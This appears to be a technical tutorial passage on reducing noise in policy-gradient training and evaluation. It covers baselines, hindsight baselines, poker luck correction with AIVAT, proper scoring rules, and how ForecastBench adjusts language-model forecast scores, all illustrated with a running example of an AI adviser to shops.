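### Is lower variance the reason baselines help?

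*Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung et al., 2021) challenges the usual explanation that baselines help because they reduce noise. Baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimizing value give exactly the same variance, as with the coefficient c of a control variate, but they can train the policy very differently.

For the shops, baselines of 81 and 121 both give a variance of 200. With 81, about 84% of updates make the policy more likely to repeat the recommendation it just made, compared with 16% for 121. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the policy starts with a 50% probability of recommending A. If it happens to recommend B three times and each shop earns the expected 100, a baseline of 81 cuts the probability of A to 28%, then 19%, then 14%. The policy then rarely recommends A, only because it chose B early on by chance. With a baseline of 121, the first recommendation of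 B raises the probability of A to 74%, so the policy keeps recommending both.

Chung and colleagues call these behaviours committal and non-committal. They construct a problem with three actions in which the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on an inferior action, while a noisier baseline always leads to the best one. Mei and colleagues extended this argument in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022). *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work as showing that the variance can be unbounded with or without a baseline, and that reducing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for training to converge. The baseline mainly makes updates less aggressive.

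These proofs concern natural policy gradients, which rescale updates so that a rarely chosen action can cause a huge change. They show that lower variance can't be the whole explanation, but they don't show that it is unimportant for ordinary training with small steps.

Garg and colleagues apply this idea by keeping the baseline at or above a threshold for correctness. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions was right, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a correct judgement and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline. In one group that average was −1.125, so a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 got an advantage of 0.125 and was reinforced. With a threshold of 0, the baseline rises to 0 and the same judgement gets an advantage of −1. In an early batch, 18% of answers were failures that GRPO reinforced.

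GRPO reinforces the less bad failure because the reward ranks failures, so this is not a bias. The threshold introduces bias when a single answer can push the group average across it. On a prompt so hard that the average would stay below 0 whatever one answer scored, the baseline is the constant 0 and the average gradient is unchanged. Much of the difference in behaviour may therefore come from a higher baseline that commits the model less to its less bad failures.

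| Training data | Method | Accuracy on the same subject | Accuracy on the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GRPO | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Coding | CoRPO | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | GRPO | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics | CoRPO | 61.5% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues emphasise the better transfer to the other subject. The gain is 1.5 points in one direction and only 0.2 in the other, and in both cases the model scores about 1.5 points lower on the subject it trained on.

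Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) give evidence for the traditional view in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained one model with each of five baselines and measured the gradient's variance relative to its squared size. One of the five, ReMax, uses the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

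| Baseline | Relative noise (ten thousands) | Mean accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.74 | 56.8% |
| RLOO | 1.67 | 56.5% |
| ReMax | 1.63 | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 1.43 | 57.8% |
| Variance-minimising | 1.34 | 59.6% |

The two least noisy methods were the most accurate, but the other three do not rank in the same order on noise and accuracy. One of the tests has only 40 questions, so its score alone has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

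Other results fit either explanation. When Xu and Ding removed their tracker, performance fell sharply, even though the procedure still subtracted the batch average. Removing the tracker made the updates noisier, but it also caused every success on an easy prompt to be strongly reinforced. In de Oliveira and colleagues' control problems, results were similar whether the baseline was a running average, a batch average or a random number, or there was no baseline at all. A modest reduction in noise may therefore help little when the method cannot identify which of many actions led to the outcome.

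Noise and aggressiveness are also connected through the learning rate. Huang and colleagues derive a rule that multiplies the largest safe step by

N × S / (1 + N × S)

N is the number of prompts in the batch, and S is the squared gradient divided by the variance of one estimate. With 400 shops, the rule allows 4% of the full step without a baseline, 50% with the constant 101 as the baseline, and 66% with a baseline predicted from last quarter's profit. A better baseline makes updates steadier at a fixed learning rate, and a developer who adjusts the rate can also train faster.

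## Removing luck that becomes visible afterwards

A baseline predicted from last quarter's profit still leaves the noise from regional demand in every update. The developer can remove that noise too by waiting for the regional figures before updating the policy and including them in the baseline. These figures are a hindsight variable, meaning one that becomes known only after the advice is given.

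*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her teammate Megan is a strong player and scores the winning goal. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected an even game, her baseline is 0 and the win reinforces everything she did, including the mistakes. Once Alice learns how good Megan is, she can use a better baseline. If teams with Megan win 90% of their games, the expected reward is 0.8, so the win is only 0.2 above the baseline, and a loss would have been 1.8 below it.

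### The independence condition

The baseline can safely include Megan's ability, because nothing Alice did could have changed it, but not the number of goals Megan scored, since some may have come from Alice's passes. In general, a hindsight variable may enter the baseline if it is independent of the action, given everything the policy knew when it acted.

The ordinary proof that a baseline adds no bias works because the score averages zero over the policy's own choices. If demand is independent of the recommendation, the policy's probabilities stay the same when we look only at shops with the same earlier records and later regional demand. The score therefore still averages zero within this group, and the baseline adds no bias.

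The condition has to hold only "given everything the policy knew". Suppose the adviser sees a weather forecast and recommends A more often when it predicts rain. Demand is then correlated with the recommendation across all shops. But among shops with the same forecast, the recommendation is a random draw, independent of how the weather turned out, so the condition holds.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition the gradient stays unbiased. They also prove that the average squared gap between reward and baseline is no larger than with an ordinary baseline, if both baselines are exact expected rewards. The gradient's variance also depends on the score, so the second result alone doesn't guarantee a lower variance. In the shop example, the score doesn't affect the comparison at p = 0.5, because its square is always 0.25. Adding regional demand to the baseline lowers the variance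 of one gradient estimate from 51 to 21, and the average of 400 estimates favours A 98.5% of the time instead of 92%.

In an experiment, the same adjustment cuts the number of shops needed from 816 to 336 per group.

Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, had already proved that such a baseline is unbiased when the policy's actions do not affect the luck. In their simplest example, a program sends each incoming computing job to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs lengthens the queues whichever server the program has just chosen, so a good choice can look bad. They gave the recorded sequence of jobs to the baseline but not to the policy. This cut the gradient variance 50-fold and raised the reward in tests by 33%. The best rule is to send each job to the shorter queue, and only the program trained with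 this baseline came close to learning it.

A baseline that depends on a long sequence of future events is hard to learn. Mao and colleagues handled this by training on the same sequences repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator. A shop can't repeat a quarter, but regional demand is a single number, so a regression on past quarters can provide the baseline.

### When the advice changes demand

One shop's promotion hardly affects regional demand. But suppose the adviser serves most of the shops in each region and recommends the same promotion to all. A is still better by 2, but 1.2 of that comes from extra shoppers drawn to the region because so many shops are running A. These shoppers are counted in regional demand, so subtracting demand leaves an advantage of only 0.8, and the average gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

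The adjustment can even reverse which promotion appears better. If promotion A cost each shop 1 in lower margins but brought in 3 through higher demand, the adjusted figures would show B ahead by 1.

Adjusting for demand is also most tempting in this case. If 40 shops share one recommendation and one level of demand, averaging their results reduces the variance from their separate luck from 84 to about 2, but the 120 from demand stays. Demand therefore accounts for 98% of the variance left in the region's average after adjusting for last quarter's profit, and only adding more regions would reduce it.

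If the head office tossed a separate coin for each shop, the A and B shops in a region would share the extra shoppers, and the comparison would miss the 1.2 with or without the adjustment. To measure the full effect, the head office has to assign promotions to whole regions. It can then adjust for causes of demand that the promotions can't influence, such as the weather or a factory closure, but not for demand itself.

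### Correcting the baseline when independence fails

Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction that keeps the gradient unbiased when the hindsight variable does depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by a ratio of two probabilities:

reward − π(a) / P(a | hindsight) × baseline

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action beforehand, and P(a | hindsight) is the probability that it took that action once the hindsight variable is also known. If the variable gives no information about the action, the ratio is 1.

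Suppose a shop earns 106 when demand is high and 96 when it is low, whichever promotion it runs. Demand is high 60% of the time under A and 40% of the time under B. Average profits are then 102 and 100, as before, but the difference comes entirely from demand. An uncorrected hindsight baseline would always equal the profit, so every update would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

If p = 0.5 and demand is high, the probability that the shop ran A rises to 0.6. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 for an A shop and 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for a B shop. When demand is low, the two ratios swap.

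| Promotion and demand | Share of cases | Ratio | Gradient estimate | Gradient estimate if 101 is subtracted from profits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 30% | 0.83 | 8.83 | 0.42 |
| A, low | 20% | 1.25 | −12.00 | 0.63 |
| B, high | 20% | 1.25 | 13.25 | 0.63 |
| B, low | 30% | 0.83 | −8.00 | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | | | 106 | 0.01 |

Both versions recover the correct gradient of 0.5. The first has a variance of 106, compared with 6 for a constant baseline of 101. Its variance is higher because the changing ratio multiplies a baseline of about 100, and Mesnard and colleagues warn that the correction can add variance in this way. Subtracting 101 first removes nearly all the noise, because the ratio then multiplies only 5 or −5.

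Real cases are harder than this example, which has no other luck and uses exact ratios. A developer would have to estimate how strongly the advice affects demand, and errors in that estimate would reintroduce bias. The correction also fails if the hindsight variable rules out an action that the policy could have taken. For example, if a sales report named the promotion, the probability of the other promotion would be zero.

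Mesnard and colleagues mostly avoid the ratio by training a network to extract a safe summary of what happened. One training objective makes the summary predict the reward, and another penalises the summary if a second network can guess the action from it. They tested this on a task where an agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and must choose the same number. Its reward is random noise minus the squared error, and afterwards it receives feedback that mixes the number, the choice and the noise.

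If the baseline used all this feedback, it would explain every reward completely, and the agent would treat all its actions as equivalent. The paper calls this "learned helplessness". With the penalty, the agent learned well even when the noise was large enough to ruin ordinary training. When there was almost no noise, it did worse than ordinary training, because the summary still contained a trace of the action and the baseline removed part of the action's effect as if it were luck. So a learned hindsight baseline can make training worse when there is little luck to remove.

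### Subtracting the luck of the cards

In poker, neither player can influence which card comes next from a shuffled deck, and everyone can calculate the probabilities. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, used this to measure a player's skill from fewer hands. Their method, later called the advantage sum, makes a correction at every chance event:

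luck = value of what happened − average value of what could have happened

The values are estimates of how much the player can expect to win from each position. The evaluator adds up the luck in a hand and subtracts it from the player's winnings.

Suppose a player draws one card from a king, a queen and a jack, then plays a betting round. On average this player wins 5 with the king, loses 1 with the queen and loses 4 with the jack, so the overall average is zero. The evaluator doesn't know these averages and uses estimates of them.

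| Card | True average result | Estimated value | Luck | Result after adjustment | Rough estimate of value | Luck | Result after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Queen | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Jack | −4 | −3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the player draws the king and wins 4, the first set of estimates gives an adjusted result of 4 − 5 = −1, because the player won less than the king was worth.

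The first set of estimates is 1 too high for every card, but it still removes all the variance due to the card, which is 14. The rough estimates reduce that variance to 6. Neither set introduces bias, because the luck always averages zero over the three cards. The luck is a control variate with c = 1, and its mean is known because the evaluator knows the deck. Better estimates remove more noise without introducing bias, as long as the evaluator fixes them before seeing the hands.

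*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) replaced expert-designed values with ones learned from data. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), short for action-informed value assessment tool, extended the method from cards to players' decisions. A good poker program randomises, for example by calling 70% of the time and folding 30%. An evaluator who has the program's strategy knows these probabilities, and can correct for the luck in the program's choices in the same way as for the luck of the cards. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program could have held, weighting each possible hand by how likely the program would have been to play it the same way.

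Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a weak program played against a copy of itself.

| What the evaluator uses | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correction for cards | 21.3 | 67% |
| The same, plus other hands the program could have held | 16.1 | 38% |
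| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

The full correction reduces the number of hands needed about tenfold, but correcting for the cards alone reduces it by only a third. Most of the gain comes from knowing the program's strategy. We can know an AI adviser's policy just as well, but correcting for its random choices would barely reduce the noise in the shops' results, because whether a shop gets A or B adds only 1 to a variance of 400.

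Before AIVAT, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of account). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

In a later match, Pluribus, a six-player poker program built by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. Kim and Sandholm recount that it finished with a loss in raw winnings, but that the AIVAT adjustment showed it to be superhuman. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reported a win rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. That is close to the 5 that strong professionals typically win, and Pluribus achieved it against professionals.

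Evaluators now use AIVAT on language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against a superhuman poker program. The results are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Raw winnings | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
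| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |

After adjustment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both lost to the superhuman program by statistically significant margins, although they seemed from raw winnings to have beaten it comfortably. For the eight best models, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between raw and adjusted results was 24, as large as the adjusted gap between the first and eighth models.

The adjustment makes much smaller differences visible. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a guide written by poker experts and tested the model against the same program. The model's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

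### Why shops are harder than poker

An evaluator of poker players knows exactly how likely each card was, but nobody knows the probability of a wet summer or a factory closure, so the average level of demand has to be estimated from past data. The average doesn't matter in a comparison between two randomised groups of shops, because it cancels out.

An error in the estimated normal level of demand does matter if the head office wants to judge one adviser in one region without a comparison group. Suppose demand there varies from quarter to quarter with the same variance of 120, and the office estimates its normal level from the past 20 quarters. The standard error of that estimate is √(120 / 20), or about 2.4, which is larger than the effect of 2. The error goes straight into the adviser's adjusted result, and adding more shops in the region doesn't reduce it.

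### Replaying a decision with the same luck

A simulator allows a more direct comparison, because it can run the same episode again with a different action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses such replays to divide credit among the many actions that lead to one outcome. The method replaces a random subset of the actions with new ones drawn from the same policy, simulates the result and compares it with the original. Each action's credit is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much the action adds to every possible subset of the others. Training on these credits instead of the rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged. Replacing later rewards in each replay with a value model's predictions can reduce the noise further, but errors in those predictions can bias the credits.

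Luck shared by the original and the replay cancels in the difference between their outcomes. The variance of the credit is proportional to 1 minus the correlation between the two outcomes. If two unrelated shops' profits each have a variance of 400, the difference between them has a variance of 800. If both shops had the same profit last quarter and the same regional demand, the correlation would be 316 / 400 = 0.79 and the variance of the difference would be 168. If they shared all their luck, the variance would be zero, and a single replay would show A's advantage of 2 exactly.

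The main test was a 100-step task in which the first action leads either to a branch where the final action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without added noise, several older methods did at least as well as the new one. When every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method did better than all ten competitors, including that of Mesnard and colleagues, while REINFORCE and PPO failed. Each episode needed twice as much simulation, but the method learned in at most a quarter as many episodes. On a second task it used 16 replays per episode, and it no longer needed less simulation in total than its competitors.

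These were tiny artificial problems, and their simulator reuses the recorded luck only while the replay takes the same action in the same situation. After that it draws new luck. For a shop that makes one choice per quarter, switching from promotion A to B would therefore redraw the whole quarter's luck, and none of it would cancel when the two promotions are compared. Keeping the luck fixed would require a model of how the same summer and customers would have affected the shop under the other promotion, and the records contain the profit under only one of them.

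## Scoring an adviser's stated probabilities

A stated probability is easier to judge than a recommendation, because the evaluator needs only the forecast and the outcome, whereas judging a recommendation requires the head office to estimate what the other promotion would have earned. Suppose the adviser says that a shop has a 0.7 chance of meeting its sales target. Once the shop has met or missed the target, a scoring rule calculates a score from the probability and the outcome. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to compare weather forecasters, and evaluators now use them on language models.

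### Why honesty gets the best Brier score

Write q for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the shop meets its target and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. If the adviser believes the chance is p, it expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is due to luck, and the adviser's forecast doesn't affect it. The first term is zero only when q equals p, so the adviser does best by stating its true belief, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.22 for a forecast of 0.6. The proof treats p as fixed, so it assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event.

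Many natural-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute distance between q and y, used in place of its square. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4q, so an adviser can lower it from 0.42 to 0.30 by stating a probability of 1 instead of 0.7.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well language models predict real events. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, its researchers Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which is (1 − √average Brier score) × 100. Always saying 0.5 gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. They first described the index as proper, then withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that for a single question it reduces to the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The flaw matters little in practice. With ten independent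 questions, the report that maximizes the expected index is already close to the forecaster's true belief. ForecastBench also takes the square root only after averaging hundreds of scores, so the index ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does.

### The log score and confident errors

The main alternative is the log score, whose penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. If an event has probability p and the adviser states q, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p, so this rule is proper too.

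The two rules differ most when a confident forecast turns out to be wrong:

| Stated probability of an event that does not happen | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier and log scores also differ in curvature, which determines how much a small error raises the expected penalty. Misstating a true chance p by a small amount d raises the expected Brier score by d², whatever p is. It raises the expected log penalty by roughly d² / (2p(1 − p)), which is 2d² when p is 0.5 but about 50d² when p is 0.99. Suppose a plan is safe with probability 0.99 and the adviser says 0.999, which understates the risk tenfold. The expected Brier score rises by less than 1%, while the expected log penalty rises by 25%.

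The log score therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters, but one confident error can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. Evaluators often cap the penalty for this reason. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) treats any probability above 0.999 as 0.999 and any below 0.001 as 0.001, so the penalty can't exceed about 6.9. A wrong forecast of 1 then gets the same penalty as a wrong forecast of 0.999.

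Under any proper scoring rule, the true probability gets the best expected score, but proper rules can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.79 has a better expected Brier score than one of 0.6 because it is closer to 0.7, but 0.6 has the better expected log score (an example from Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*). For this reason, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes choosing a rule as a value judgment. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterward provides another way to search for a preferred result.

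### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score doesn't show what a forecaster is doing wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability:

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is higher when the adviser can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the events.

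Suppose the adviser makes these forecasts for 100 shops:

| Stated chance | Shops | Share that met the target | Squared gap from stated chance | Squared gap from overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| All | 100 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The score is 0.020 − 0.008 + 0.250 = 0.262. An adviser that said 0.5 for every shop would score 0.250, with perfect calibration and no resolution. The first adviser can tell stronger shops from weaker ones, but its overconfidence raises its score by more than this ability lowers it. If it said 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.3 and 0.8, its score would improve to 0.242.

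With so few shops, some of the calibration error is due to chance. A perfectly calibrated adviser making forecasts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the same numbers of shops would still have an average error of about 0.007.

### A less noisy score of something else

The Brier score of an honest forecast varies less than the outcome does. The score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and those two values differ by 1 − 2p. The outcome's two values differ by 1 and it has a variance of p(1 − p), so the score's variance is

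p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

| True chance | Variance of the outcome | Variance of an honest forecast's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |

The Brier score measures how much the adviser knew about the outcome, not how good the outcome was, so it doesn't reduce noise in the sense that CUPED or a baseline does. An adviser who correctly gives every shop no chance of meeting its target gets a perfect score even though every shop fails. The zero at 0.5 also gives no information about how good the outcome was, because a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The head office can learn from Brier scores whose probabilities to trust, but not whether promotion A beats promotion B.

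### Two forecasters, the same questions

Suppose one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6 on many independent questions whose true chance is 0.7. Their expected scores differ by 0.01. If the event happens, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If it doesn't, the first is worse by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.21 × 0.20²), or 0.092, which is about nine times its mean.

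As with the shops, to detect a difference four times in five, the mean difference must be 2.8 standard errors. With the Brier score, that takes 2.8² × 0.0084 / 0.01², or about 660 questions. The log score would need about 690. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster would have the better Brier score about 12% of the time.

If the two forecasters answer different questions, their scores no longer share the same random outcomes, so the variances add. The 0.7 forecasts contribute 0.0336 and the 0.6 forecasts 0.0084, for a total of 0.042. Each forecaster must then answer about 3,300 questions, five times as many as in the paired comparison.

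In the paired comparison, the second forecaster's score acts as a baseline for the first forecaster's score. Both scores contain much of the same luck, which subtracting the baseline removes. The first forecaster's report doesn't affect the baseline, so honest reporting remains optimal. The subtraction also cancels differences in difficulty, which would add noise to an unpaired comparison.

When one of two forecasters is exactly right, telling them apart takes about 31 × p(1 − p) / gap² questions, where p is the correct probability and gap is the difference between their forecasts. Separating an adviser who correctly says 0.55 from one who says 0.50 therefore takes about 3,100 questions. The questions also have to be independent, and questions about shops in one region are not, because the shops share the same demand.

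### When the questions differ

Forecasters often answer different questions, and some questions are much easier. A forecaster who states the true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on events with a chance of 0.5, but 0.09 on events with a chance of 0.1. An adviser can therefore look skilled by forecasting only for shops whose results are nearly certain. *An IRT forecasting model* suggests correcting for this with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

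ForecastBench has this problem because new models arrive every month and old questions expire. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and half from data series such as inflation. For the data questions, it fits a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

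Suppose forecaster X scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2, while Y scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.45 on question 3. X has the better average, 0.20 against 0.35. But Y did better by 0.05 on question 2, the only one both answered, and the model's estimate of the difference between them is also 0.05. Questions 1 and 3 don't affect the estimate, because only one forecaster answered each and there is no other score to show how hard it was.

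For market questions, ForecastBench's main leaderboard subtracts the Brier score the market price would have earned from each forecaster's Brier score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the calculation from the published code. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average score over all questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to a Brier Index of 75.6. A forecaster who submitted the market's price on the due date would get 72.3.

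That reference point matters because the questions come with a slightly older market price, and copying that price scores well. Without a price, ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5, barely better than always saying 0.5. With a price, the median was 68.1, below the 70.9 that exact copying would have earned. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, while none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

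The market adjustment can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from each forecaster's score. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirmed this in 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. The adjustment is useful only when forecasters answered different questions. Dominus reports that in simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

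Subtracting the market's score in full may still be too much. Dominus found that when the market's score on a question is 1 unit higher, the average forecaster's score is only 0.67 units higher. In control-variate terms, the best c is about 0.67, while ForecastBench uses 1. Full subtraction therefore favours forecasters who happened to get questions on which the market did badly. For the superforecasters, though, Dominus estimates that the mix of questions changed the adjusted score by only 0.0006.

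The published index can also change when a forecaster makes no new forecasts. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. It fell because the market's average score, which is used to calculate everyone's index, rose as new questions resolved. Comparisons over time should therefore use the adjusted score.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected that the humans and the AI systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound, and the institute says that the extrapolation from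 2024 grows less reliable over time. The lack of a detected difference is therefore weak evidence that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

No adjustment for difficulty can correct for forecasters who choose questions on which they have special knowledge. Suppose an adviser beats the crowd by 0.02 on shops it knows well and loses by 0.02 on the rest. If it answers only for the shops it knows well, its adjusted score shows a 0.02 advantage, although its average advantage over all shops is zero. ForecastBench limits this selection by requiring entrants to answer 95% of the questions and filling in 0.5 for any they skip.

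### Scoring against a better forecast

Some questions take years to resolve, and even quick ones resolve with a lot of luck. Proxy scoring replaces the outcome with another forecast, made later or with better information. If the proxy averages p for events whose true chance is p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + variance of the proxy

Only the luck term has changed, so honesty is still optimal. A later forecast can meet the condition because someone who updates correctly doesn't expect to revise a probability in any particular direction.

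Suppose an analyst who has seen half the quarter's sales supplies the proxy for scoring the forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.6. The analyst's probabilities average 0.7 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their variance is therefore 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the outcomes, so about 31 questions are enough to compare the forecasters, instead of 660.

The gain depends entirely on the proxy's average. If the analyst is slightly pessimistic and averages 0.65, the two forecasters tie no matter how many questions they answer. If the average is below 0.65, the worse forecaster wins. The same risk arises whenever predictions are substituted for outcomes.

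*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2021) proves that replacing the outcome with a less variable proxy that has the right average preserves the ranking of forecasts and makes score differences less noisy. The paper includes a simulation in which four forecasters predict how much a price will fluctuate the next day. One used the same kind of model that had generated the data, and three used cruder ones. When the outcome was the squared daily price change, the score differences over 1,000 days were at most about one standard error, too small to separate the forecasters. When fluctuation was measured from price changes every five minutes, the differences grew to between 3.5 and 4 standard errors. That proxy is unusually good because it measures the target more finely and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion.

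The results are less clear when the proxy is the crowd's opinion. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1. With up to four questions, it was slightly better than real outcomes at picking the better of two forecasters. With 30 questions, it was right an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for real outcomes. One would expect this pattern from a proxy with little noise but some bias.

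A crowd proxy works only if its average is right given everything the adviser knows, so it can penalize an adviser for knowing something useful that the crowd doesn't. Suppose a shop's owner tells the adviser that the road outside will close, which lowers the shop's chance of meeting its target to 0.4. The crowd hasn't heard and still says 0.7. An adviser that honestly reports 0.4 scores 0.09, while one that repeats the crowd's figure scores a perfect 0.

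*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the few experiments on whether people forecast well when their reward doesn't depend on the true result. In one, proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another, people forecast film revenues for a reward based on closeness to the median answer. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions, where the reward depended on the true result.

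An evaluator can score a stated probability against a proxy until the outcome is known, then rescore it against the outcome. ForecastBench (2025) used the crowd's forecast as the proxy for market questions until they resolved.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. In a contest with one prize, forecasters instead want the best chance of finishing first. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, showed that people who want to beat a rival should typically push their stated probabilities towards 0 or 1.

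*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a forecaster competing with a rival for a prize. She believes an event has a 0.8 chance and knows that her rival will say 0.9. If she says 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she says 0.95, she wins whenever it happens, so reporting a probability she believes is too high raises her chance of the prize from 0.2 to 0.8.

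The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that honest forecasts do not always give an expert the best chance of winning, even when there are many questions to average out luck. It also shows that a clear leader can be tempted to state a less extreme probability than they believe. Suppose an expert knows that each event has a 0.9 chance of going the likelier way, while all rivals say 0.5. An expert who honestly says 0.9 wins if more than 70% of the events go the likelier way. Saying 0.7 lowers that threshold to 60%, which makes winning more likely but worsens the expert's expected score.

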